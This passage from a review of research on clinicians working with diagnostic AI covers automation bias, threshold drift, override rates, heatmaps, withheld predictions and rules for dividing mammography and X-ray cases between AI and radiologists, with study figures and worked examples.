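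Recalling a woman for further tests doesn't guarantee a diagnosis. Of the 119 Swiss interval cancers that Subelack and colleagues studied, 16 were in women whose further tests after the earlier screening, including some biopsies, had not found the cancer. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is more sensitive than a mammogram and could find some cancers that are otherwise invisible. But, as Martiniussen and colleagues point out, most women with high AI scores do not have cancer, so offering all of them an MRI would mean many needless scans.

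Moshina and colleagues note, however, that a woman recalled because of a wrong mark might still have her cancer found elsewhere in the breast. On that view, some of the 36 London women whose images had wrongly placed boxes also lost a chance of early diagnosis.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Aberdeen that ran an AI called Mia alongside ordinary double reading of 10,889 women. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom the ordinary process had decided not to recall. Senior readers looked at these cases again, with instructions to recall for subtle changes as well as obvious ones. They recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer, and in seven the cancer was invasive. Human arbiters had earlier reviewed four of these 11 women and decided not to recall them.

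One cancer for every five recalls is about as good as the centre's ordinary recalls, so acting on an AI's flag can lead to a diagnosis when an experienced reader also sees something. The readers dismissed the other 1,290 flags, most often (54%) because earlier images showed no notable change. They spent less than half a minute on most of the 1,345 cases. De Vries and colleagues do not yet have the follow-up to show how many of the women whose flags were dismissed had cancer.

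### Thresholds that stopped fitting

The London arbiters judged an AI whose threshold suited the mammograms they were reading. In the companion study, researchers connected the AI to two working London services in late 2023, where it read 9,266 new cases without affecting anyone's care. They had chosen its thresholds using mammograms from about 2016, and those thresholds did not suit the new cases.

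| Share of women flagged | Service 1: first reader | AI | Service 2: first reader | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 3.8% | 11.3% | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| After the change of threshold | 4.7% | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% |

The AI distinguished cancers from healthy breasts equally well on the old and new mammograms, with an AUC of 0.98 on both. But its scores had drifted upwards, so a threshold that used to suit the two services now produced far too many flags. New equipment was probably one cause, since in the older data the AI had flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of mammography machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. Human readers had also become less likely to recall women since 2016, which widened the gap between the AI's flags and their recalls.

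If the AI had decided recalls alone, it would have called back more than one woman in nine until someone noticed. Arbiters would have dismissed most of those flags, which is a good practical reason to keep them, although the extra cases would have taken a lot of their time. Arbiters would help less if the AI drifted toward flagging too few women, because they would see fewer cases and only the first reader could catch what the AI missed. The researchers discovered the London drift by monitoring the overall recall rate, and a screening service would need to do the same whether or not people reviewed each flag.

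### Second readers who know, or don't know, that the first was an AI

In London the arbiters always knew which opinion came from the AI, so the study can't separate their view of the AI from their view of its marks. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) randomly varied whether readers knew the source. Four radiologists in France acted as second readers for 220 women and made the final decision. The first reader was an AI in about half of the cases and one of five other radiologists in the rest. The second readers saw the first reader's marks as plain boxes, and learned in only half of the cases whether a person or an AI had placed them.

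Across both kinds of first reader, the second readers made 1,760 decisions, each on one breast.

| First reading | Second reader agreed | Second reader overrode |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer correctly marked | 303 | 13 |
| Cancer missed | 32 | 20 |
| Healthy breast correctly passed | 943 | 55 |
| False alarm | 201 | 193 |

They were right in 213 of their 281 overrides, mostly because they removed false alarms.

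The final decisions were still less accurate when the AI had read first (80.8% correct) than when a radiologist had (85.0%). On its own, the AI was about as sensitive as the radiologists but less specific (71.5% against 84.5%), and the second readers could not remove all of the extra false alarms.

To isolate the second readers' behaviour, Sossavi and colleagues compared cases in which the first reading had been equally right or equally wrong. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when an AI had read first, which is a smaller effect than doubling the correction rate. The difference came mainly from the AI's false alarms, some of which may have been easier to recognise. The second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large harmless calcifications but only 21% of those on harmless masses.

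The effect of telling readers the source is easier to interpret, because the readers who were told were chosen at random. The correction rate was 13.6% when readers did not know who had read first and 19.1% when they did. Before the study, all of them had read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, which would have been useful only if they knew they were reviewing the AI's work.

The direction of these effects is more credible than their size because the set of cases was unusual. Cancer was present in 85 of the 220 women, and the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. Sossavi and colleagues estimate that the same behaviour in ordinary screening would mean recalling 21% of women after an AI first reading and 17% after a human one, several times the rate in real programmes.

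The second readers dismissed 13 correctly marked cancers, all of them marked by the AI. They dismissed none that a radiologist had marked, although there were about as many of those. Distrust of AI can't be the whole explanation, because in six of the 13 cases the second reader did not know that the marks came from an AI. Most of the cancers were small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 millimetres. In one of the published examples, the AI had also put a box on a healthy area in the other breast.

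## Following wrong AI readings, and attempts to make reliance selective, 2022 to 2026

The French second readers who dismissed 13 correctly marked cancers also let about half of the first readers' false alarms stand. The same clinicians can reject too many correct readings and accept too many wrong ones, so persuading them to trust an AI more will remove some errors and add others.

The clinician in the first worked example overrode 10% of the AI's 900 correct readings and 50% of its 100 wrong ones, and so made 140 errors. If a training course persuaded this clinician to override half as often, whether the AI was right or wrong, the clinician would reject 45 correct readings instead of 90 but accept 75 wrong ones instead of 50. The total would fall to 120 errors, which is an improvement if all errors do equal harm. But if the AI's errors are mostly missed cancers and the clinician's are mostly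 false alarms, patients could end up worse off. To avoid that risk, the clinician would have to accept more correct readings without accepting more wrong ones.

### Wrong suggestions from an invented AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how far radiologists would follow bad advice from a made-up AI. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a real system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide on the next step. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group.

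| Experience | Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This compares correct with wrong suggestions, not aided with unaided reading, so the radiologists would have made some of these errors anyway. But a gap of around 60 points in the two less experienced groups is hard to explain without the suggestions.

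The radiologists also overrode about a fifth of the correct suggestions. If the percentages in the table hold for the 40 test mammograms, the least experienced group was right about 62% of the time and the most experienced about 71%, while the AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time. The least experienced radiologists therefore did worse than a deliberately poor AI, because they overrode many of its correct suggestions and caught few of its errors.

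*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures to practice, because the AI system was simulated. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row and had no reason to expect that almost a third of the rest would be wrong.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does compare readings made with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the walls of arteries, in 20 brain scans. When the AI had wrongly marked something harmless as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Each group had only three readers, so the exact figures mean little, but both experiments suggest that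 experience helps people resist false alarms.

### Cancers that the AI had missed

An AI's false alarm marks a spot for the reader to examine, but when the AI misses a cancer, nothing on the screen prompts a second look. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied both kinds of error with ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with Lunit's AI. The set included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 false alarms in healthy women.

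On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (10 cancers) unaided to 39% (five or six) with the AI, despite their long experience.

The readers became more accurate on the AI's false alarms. Their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, or from three healthy women correctly passed to five or six. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives an example that may explain why wrong marks helped. The AI marked three areas on a normal mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman when they read alone, but only two did with the AI. A reader who was already worried about a spot may have found a score of 35 reassuring.

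The readers may also have been less willing to recall anyone the second time, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. All of them read without AI first, so the experiment can't fully separate the AI's effect from that of a second reading. But a second reading alone seems unlikely to make experienced readers miss four or five more cancers out of 14.

Readers searched slightly less when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye-tracking cameras recorded 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second instead of 0.47. On the AI's false alarms, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers, who link the undetected cancers to this reduced search. But a 6% drop in the fixation rate seems too small to nearly halve the number of cancers found. Readers probably also looked at some of these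 cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them, which Karssemeijer would have called an interpretation error.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reported a similar shift of attention with a better result. With AI support, radiologists looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. Looking where the AI points is a good strategy as long as the AI is usually right.

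The two results are compatible. Suppose an AI marks 90 of 100 cancers, and readers' sensitivity on the other ten falls by 32 percentage points when they use it. They miss about three more of those ten, but they still find more cancers overall if the marks lead them to at least four more among the 90. A screening programme can therefore find more cancers with AI even though its readers find fewer of the ones that the AI misses.

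Taib and colleagues advise developers to choose thresholds that miss fewer cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false prompts. They also advise against adding prompts, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more. Lowering the threshold of the same AI would normally add prompts, so developers could follow both recommendations only with a more accurate AI. In the London arbitration study, arbiters dismissed thousands of false flags but also dozens of cancers, which is another reason for caution.

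### Faster chest X-ray readings that were no more accurate

Studies that plant AI errors, or use cases chosen for their errors, exaggerate how often clinicians meet bad advice. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich instead tested four commercial AI tools on the chest X-rays of 1,200 consecutive patients, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience read every case once unaided and once with each tool, in sessions 14 days apart.

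None of the tools consistently improved accuracy. For lung nodules and fluid around the lungs, some radiologists did worse with some tools because they reported more findings that were not there. But three of the five radiologists read faster, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident. A busy department might well want to save that time, 10 to 28 minutes per 100 cases, even without a gain in accuracy.

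The radiologists may have been accepting the tools' false alarms, as the researchers worry, but they may also have lowered their own thresholds, and some of the extra findings may have been real. The reference standard was the original clinical report, supplemented by CT where available. If the reporting radiologist had missed a faint nodule and no CT followed, the study would have counted anyone who accepted the AI's correct mark as wrong. The added confidence is a clearer concern, because radiologists who grow more confident without becoming more accurate become less well calibrated.

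### Five years of AI for blood clots in the lungs

Clinicians who use the same AI for years might learn which of its readings to trust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied a large academic hospital system that introduced an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The data cover 117,063 CT scans ordered for suspected embolism between 2012 and 2024. Eight sites began using the AI between 2019 and 2022. When it detected a clot, the radiologist saw an orange alert and the key image with the suspicious region highlighted.

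Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative readings and 84% of its positive ones. The difference comes largely from the rarity of clots, though Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take it to mean that radiologists accept negative readings more readily. Radiologists overrode the AI about equally often in each direction, rejecting a positive reading in 1.7% of all scans and diagnosing a clot against a negative one in 1.6%. Overrides were a larger share of positive readings only because the AI flagged just 11% of scans.

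Early in the rollout, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the AI's positive readings. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. They disagreed with 2 to 3% of negative readings throughout.

Radiologists either learned to stop making harmful overrides, if nearly all the AI's flags were correct, or stopped catching its errors (automation bias), if many were wrong. An independent reference standard could show which happened, but the only diagnosis in these records is the radiologist's own, made with the AI's answer on the screen.

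Diagnosis rates offer a partial check on whether radiologists began accepting false flags. The AI flags 11% of scans, so accepting 18 more of every 100 flags would by itself add about two diagnoses per 100 scans. Radiologists diagnosed an embolism in 10.1% of scans before the AI arrived and 10.3% afterwards, so there is no sign that they began accepting false flags on a large scale. However, they may also have dropped some of their own suspicions when the AI found nothing, which would hide an increase. The patients also changed, as the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%. Mortality stayed about the same, but so few decisions depended on a disagreement with the AI that even harmful overrides might not have visibly affected it.

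Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also looked at patients who had another scan within 30 days. Only 1,375 of the 35,896 patients did, and very few of those had been the subject of a disagreement.

| First scan | Patients rescanned | Both found a clot on the second scan | Both found none | Only the radiologist found one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI found a clot, the radiologist did not | 26 | 8 | 17 | 1 |
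| The radiologist found a clot, the AI did not | 48 | 7 | 26 | 15 |

The second scans can't reliably show whether the first readings were correct. They suggest that the radiologists were right to reject about two-thirds of the flags in the first row and wrong about half of their own diagnoses in the second. But a clot on the second scan may have formed after the first, and one on the first scan may have dissolved, especially if the patient had received blood thinners, the usual treatment. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36% of second scans. The 26 patients in the first row are also only about 5% of those whose flags the radiologists had rejected, and they probably came back because they were still unwell.

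Differences between radiologists make it unlikely that they all learned how good the AI was. After five years, some still rejected about half of its positive readings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients differed greatly, the two groups could not both have been right about the same AI. Chance exaggerates the spread, because half of the radiologists read about five or fewer of these scans a month, which would include at most about seven positive AI readings a year. That is too few to learn much from, so any real learning probably took place among the busiest readers. Years of experience did not clearly predict who disagreed with the AI.

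Radiologists who paid more attention to the AI did not always agree with it more. Those who opened the AI's key image for about 26% of its alerts agreed with 91% of its positive readings, while those who opened it for 8% and those who opened it for 45% each agreed with about 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group ignored the alerts, while the 45% group checked them critically. If so, two departments with the same override rate could be using the AI in very different ways.

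### Liability for a missed diagnosis

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention that agreement may also be growing because hospitals want to avoid missed diagnoses and the liability that may follow. If a radiologist dismisses a correct flag, the record shows that the computer had found the clot, which could look bad in court.

This pressure would discourage radiologists only from dismissing positive AI readings, because one who diagnoses a clot against a negative reading runs no added risk of missing one. In the hospital data, only rejections of positive readings became rarer, which fits that pattern, but learning could have produced the same result. In breast screening, where arbiters spare about 25 healthy women a recall for every cancer they dismiss, fear of liability could lead to many more needless recalls.

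Dratsch has suggested that making radiologists feel accountable for their own decisions could reduce automation bias, according to RSNA. That may be true of accountability in general, but if radiologists face heavier legal penalties for misses than for false alarms, they can protect themselves by accepting every AI flag.

### Reading before or after the AI

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's. He considers this the easiest protection against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. He also recommends that radiologists record every disagreement with the AI, so that their department can learn where it fails.

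*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters if radiologists answer before or after seeing the AI's answers. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image. The other eight gave provisional answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's. The reference standard was the majority opinion of at least ten radiologists.

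On findings where radiologists seldom disagree, those who answered before seeing the AI's reading were right 94% of the time when the AI was correct, compared with 96% for those who saw it at once. When the AI was wrong, those who answered first were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. At these rates, answering first would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of all findings. The groups were small, however, and differences of this size could be due to chance.

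Readers who answered before seeing the AI's output later revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. They may have revised so few partly because going back through a list of 33 findings was tedious. Tschandl and colleagues' readers also answered first, but they had only one diagnosis to reconsider, and they switched to the AI's diagnosis in about half of the disagreements.

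Radiologists who saw the AI's reading immediately were also more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Asking a colleague is often a sensible alternative to accepting or overriding the AI, and a workflow that discourages it has a drawback that accuracy figures don't measure.

The alerts in the German screening software combine the two orders, because they appear only after the radiologist has judged a mammogram normal. They can cause a needless recall but can't lead a radiologist to drop a correct suspicion, though the "normal" tags in the worklist still could.

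### Heatmaps and marked regions

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment on reading order and AI explanations that Pesapane also led in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, in three sessions at least a month apart. They read first unaided, then with an AI's suggested category, and finally with the category and a heatmap, a coloured overlay of the areas that most influenced the AI. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category.

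| Altered suggestions | Category only | Category and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown first: readers followed the wrong suggestion | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| AI shown second: readers gave up a correct first answer for it | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Giving their own answer before seeing the AI's did little to protect these radiologists from its errors, but heatmaps appear to have halved the number of wrong suggestions they followed. The least experienced readers improved most. When they saw the AI's answer first, heatmaps reduced the share of wrong suggestions they followed from 41.7% to 20.0%. Even the most experienced readers still followed about one in six.

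Heatmaps may work less well in practice, for two reasons. First, the session with heatmaps came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same mammograms for the third time. Second, the researchers had altered the AI's category, but the heatmap presumably still reflected what the AI had originally computed, so a radiologist could have noticed that the two did not match. When a real AI mistakes a harmless scar for a cancer, the heatmap will highlight the scar and support the mistake.

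In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the invented AI also came with a heatmap, and even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half of the time when its suggestion was wrong. Pesapane himself warns trainees that a heatmap shows where the AI responded but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

The effect on correct advice is less clear. On the unaltered cases, accuracy rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with the AI and the heatmap. Because that gain combines the effects of both, it doesn't show whether the heatmap made readers more or less willing to accept correct suggestions. A display that made readers more sceptical in general would also lead them to follow fewer errors, but they would override more correct suggestions.

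### Withholding some of the AI's answers

Software could hide predictions that are likely to mislead and leave those decisions to the clinician. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 hospital clinicians, few if any of them radiologists. The clinicians read case descriptions, each with a chest X-ray, of patients with acute respiratory failure. They decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways), or any combination of these.

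All the clinicians began with three cases without AI. For the next six, half of them saw the AI's score for each of the three conditions. The other half saw the same scores, except that the researchers had replaced some, about 90% of which were wrong, with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. Before starting, this group had to confirm they understood that the message did not mean the patient was free of the condition.

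The following results are for the predictions that the researchers had set aside.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians missed more treatments when a message replaced the AI's prediction than when they had no AI, even though they had confirmed that the message was neutral. They may still have taken it as a hint that the condition was absent, as Taib's readers seem to have done with unmarked areas. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily and made the others easier to overlook. They consider undertreatment the more dangerous error in these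 patients.

The effect was weaker among the 78 clinicians who had used decision support tools before. Their rate of missed treatments was 35% without AI and 37% when the prediction was withheld, while the rate among the other 181 rose from 30% to 43%. Familiarity with the tools may help, but these 78 clinicians were also older and included more physicians, and the experiment was too small to compare the groups reliably.

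When the AI was right, its help raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 76% to 81% among clinicians who saw every score, and to 83% among those who saw only some. The AI's own answers would have achieved 91%, so these clinicians, too, overrode many correct predictions as well as following wrong ones.

Jabbour and colleagues could choose which predictions to withhold because they knew the diagnoses. A hospital would have to withhold predictions the AI was uncertain about, some of which would be correct. On their figures, hiding a wrong prediction raises clinicians' accuracy by about five points. Hiding a correct one lowers it by at least five, if clinicians then do no better than they do without AI. Withholding would therefore improve accuracy only if more than half of the hidden predictions were wrong. But a well-calibrated AI that answers yes or no is right at least half of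 the time even on its least certain cases, because otherwise the opposite answer would be right more often.

This estimate is rough, because the correct predictions tended to be on easier cases, where clinicians needed less help. The chest X-ray experiment is more encouraging, because radiologists there were more accurate without the AI's uncertain predictions than with them. But those radiologists had no AI on the screen when they worked without a prediction, whereas Jabbour's clinicians saw a notice that the AI had declined to answer.

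## Dividing cases between AI and clinician, 2022 to 2026

Hiding doubtful AI answers still leaves every decision to the clinician, including those on which the AI is nearly always right. A hospital could instead let the AI decide the cases it reads reliably and give the rest to clinicians. This would prevent clinicians from overriding the AI on its cases when it is right, but also from correcting it when it is wrong.

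Suppose an AI is confident about 700 of 1,000 cases and unsure about the other 300.

| | AI right | Clinician right |
|---|---|---|
| 700 cases where the AI is confident | 686 (98%) | 651 (93%) |
| 300 cases where the AI is unsure | 210 (70%) | 240 (80%) |
| All 1,000 cases | 896 | 891 |

If the AI decides the 700 cases and the clinician decides the 300, they get 686 + 240 = 926 right, 30 more than the AI alone. The clinician doesn't have to learn when to trust the AI. Patel and colleagues applied the same kind of rule to pneumonia X-rays in 2019, sending only the algorithm's doubtful cases to radiologists.

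An AI's confidence is not enough to justify such a rule, because cases that are easy for the AI are often easy for people too. If the clinician were right on 99% of the 700, leaving them to the AI would add seven errors. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a general version of this point for fixed rules that turn the probabilities given by two or more readers into a yes or no. Unless a rule in effect always follows the same reader, it will do worse than the least accurate reader in at least one situation, even if every reader's probabilities are well calibrated.

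The theorem means that a hospital needs evidence of how its clinicians and its AI perform on the same cases before it chooses a rule for dividing the work. The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that such rules usually fail.

### Decision referral in German screening data

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) tested a division of this kind, which they call decision referral. Their data came from almost 1.2 million mammography examinations at eight German screening sites. Vara, which made the software used in the later German screening study, paid for the work and employed several of the researchers.

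Their AI gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and two thresholds determine what happens next:

- If the score is below the lower threshold, the AI classes the examination as normal.
- If the score is between the thresholds, a radiologist decides without seeing the AI's reading.
- If the score is above the upper threshold, the AI classes the examination as suspicious.

The researchers set the thresholds on one group of examinations and tested them on others. In the main version, they set the lower threshold so that 97% of cancers scored above it, and the upper one so that 98% of healthy women scored below it. The table shows the results at two sites that had contributed nothing to the AI's development. The data from these sites included 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations, weighted to resemble a real screening population.

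| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations correctly classed as normal by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, unaided | 87.2% | 93.4% | |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | |
| Decision referral, main version | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, set to save more work | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, set to find more cancers | 91.8% | 92.6% | 44.5% |

The AI alone was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but decision referral was better than either the AI or the radiologist alone. The AI's mistakes were concentrated among examinations with middling scores, which went to the radiologist. The AI's AUC was 0.951 on all examinations and 0.982 on those it decided itself.

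Among 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer, one radiologist would flag about 52 of the cancers and 656 healthy women. Decision referral would flag about 54 of the cancers and 567 healthy women. The gain in accuracy is modest, and the larger benefit is that the radiologist would read far fewer mammograms. The last two rows of the table show how a programme could trade some of one benefit for more of the other.

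At the lower threshold, about 3% of cancers are among the examinations classed as normal, and a radiologist would have spotted some of these. The totals don't show this loss. Sensitivity could rise only if the AI's suspicious readings led to the detection of more cancers than were lost this way.

These results come from a simulation on old records, and the only cancers in it were those found by screening. The radiologist's sensitivity of 87.2% is therefore the share of those cancers that one of the two original readers had flagged. The simulation can't show how decision referral would affect interval cancers, and its sensitivities are not comparable with those from the London study, which included cancers found up to 39 months later.

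Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI reading. But in the product they proposed, a radiologist could reject both the prefilled normal reports and the warnings shown after the radiologist judged normal a mammogram that the AI had flagged as suspicious. German radiologists who later used Vara's software in practice rejected more than a thousand of its alerts. If clinicians are free to ignore the division of work, they can still override the AI when it is right as well as when it is wrong.

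### Learning where the clinician is better

Leibig and colleagues tried several pairs of thresholds and chose one that raised sensitivity without lowering specificity. CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from past cases when to defer to a clinician. It relies on the AI's confidence scores, according to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*.

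The basic method is to sort old cases by the AI's score and compare how often the AI and the clinicians were right in each score range. Suppose the AI was right 99% of the time and clinicians 97% among cases scored below 0.1, while the AI was right 70% of the time and clinicians 85% among cases scored between 0.3 and 0.4. New cases scored below 0.1 would then go to the AI, and those scored between 0.3 and 0.4 would go to a clinician. A hospital needs only the scores, the clinicians' readings and the final diagnoses to do this, so it doesn't have to retrain the AI or examine its internal workings.

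The CT study applied a related idea to scarring of the liver. Its radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the AI was better at recognising early scarring. A decision model that drew on both reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74 to 92%. Such a large reduction is possible only where the AI and the radiologist have clearly different strengths, and those strengths might differ at a hospital with different scanners or less experienced radiologists.

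### When a radiologist's reading is worth its cost

Accuracy is not the only consideration, because a radiologist's time costs money and an additional AI reading costs almost nothing. Agarwal and colleagues used their chest X-ray data to work out which cases should go to the AI, to an unaided radiologist or to an aided one. For each level of the AI's prediction, they chose the option with the lowest total of

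*m* × (expected harm from wrong decisions) + (cost of reading).

Harm is measured in missed diagnoses, with a false alarm counting as half a miss. The dollar cost of one missed diagnosis is *m*. A radiologist's reading costs $10 with or without AI, because the AI's predictions did not save radiologists time, and the AI's reading is free.

Suppose that, among patients with a given AI prediction, the AI's errors do as much harm as six missed diagnoses per 100 patients, and a radiologist's errors do as much as four. Paying a radiologist $10 per case then prevents the equivalent of 0.02 missed diagnoses per patient, which is worthwhile if a missed diagnosis costs more than $500.

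The detailed results concern airspace opacity. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, more cases go to radiologists, but they never take part in more than about 51%. In most of those cases, they should work without the AI. Compared with sending every X-ray to an unaided radiologist, the division that does the least harm also saves $4.90 per patient, about half the cost of reading.

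The allocation would change if radiologists combined the evidence perfectly. Seeing the AI's prediction would never make them do worse, so they would use it in every case they read. Even if a miss cost $10,000, the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone, because in those cases a radiologist would reach the same decision and the reading would be wasted. Radiologists would read the other 79% with the AI's prediction. The argument for keeping radiologists and AI apart therefore depends on how radiologists use the predictions now, and better training or a better display could weaken it.

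Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists and AI should mostly work separately. That is sensible for a task on which AI help brings no average gain. It would be a mistake to extend the conclusion to all image reading, since AI help improved the results of South Korean breast specialists and of many readers of skin lesions.

The calculation also treats one finding at a time. If the AI determines whether a patient has an opacity but a radiologist must still check the same X-ray for a broken rib, the hospital saves very little. To save a whole reading, the AI would have to be reliable on everything the treating physician might need to know.

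### How people respond to the rule

No radiologist worked under these delegation rules, so the calculation assumes that radiologists would read their share of the cases as they had read the full set. But radiologists who know that the AI has handled the easy cases could take more care over the rest, or rely more heavily on any advice they see.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this with members of the public, who judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The AI, GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these probabilities. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. The researchers used the results to design several rules, which they tried on about 2,000 new participants.

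| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, always seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

Both ways of dividing the statements did better than always giving people the AI's help. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The best formula for combining people's answers with the AI's would have reached 75.3%, so dividing the statements achieved nearly all of the possible gain.

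People put in less effort when the AI was confident. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave a 100% probability that it was true than when it gave 50%. Averaged over all statements, showing the probabilities cut their time by only about 8% and barely reduced the accuracy of their own judgement. When the AI was confident, the bigger problem was that people departed from its assessments, which were usually right.

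Receiving only uncertain statements did not noticeably harm participants' performance. The researchers had used the first stage, in which people judged statements of every kind, to predict that the division without AI help would reach 74.8%, almost exactly what they later measured. That is encouraging, but participants judged only a few statements under each rule and learned the answer after each one, whereas a radiologist might work for years under such a rule with little feedback.

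These participants also differed from the radiologists in why they discounted the AI. Their main error was overconfidence in their own judgement. Correcting it would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would have added 0.1. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves. Letting the AI decide the cases where it is confident avoids the losses from both errors on those cases.

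The human share of the work shrinks as the AI improves. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, they predicted that people would still do better than the new model on 13.9% of statements, but by so little that the best division of work would hardly beat the AI alone. A hospital that replaces its AI would have to work out again how to divide cases between the AI and its clinicians.

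### One radiologist or two in Sweden

Sweden's MASAI trial put a more cautious division into practice. The AI's score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, and the radiologists decided whom to recall. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored mammograms from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 while two read those scored 10. Lund University says the AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

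The researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The figures for cancers found at screening and readings saved come from a review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

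| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Change in number of readings | −44.2% | |

The trial was randomised and radiologists worked under the rule with real patients, so it measured both the gain in accuracy and the saving in work. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to one reader, which works out to about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2.

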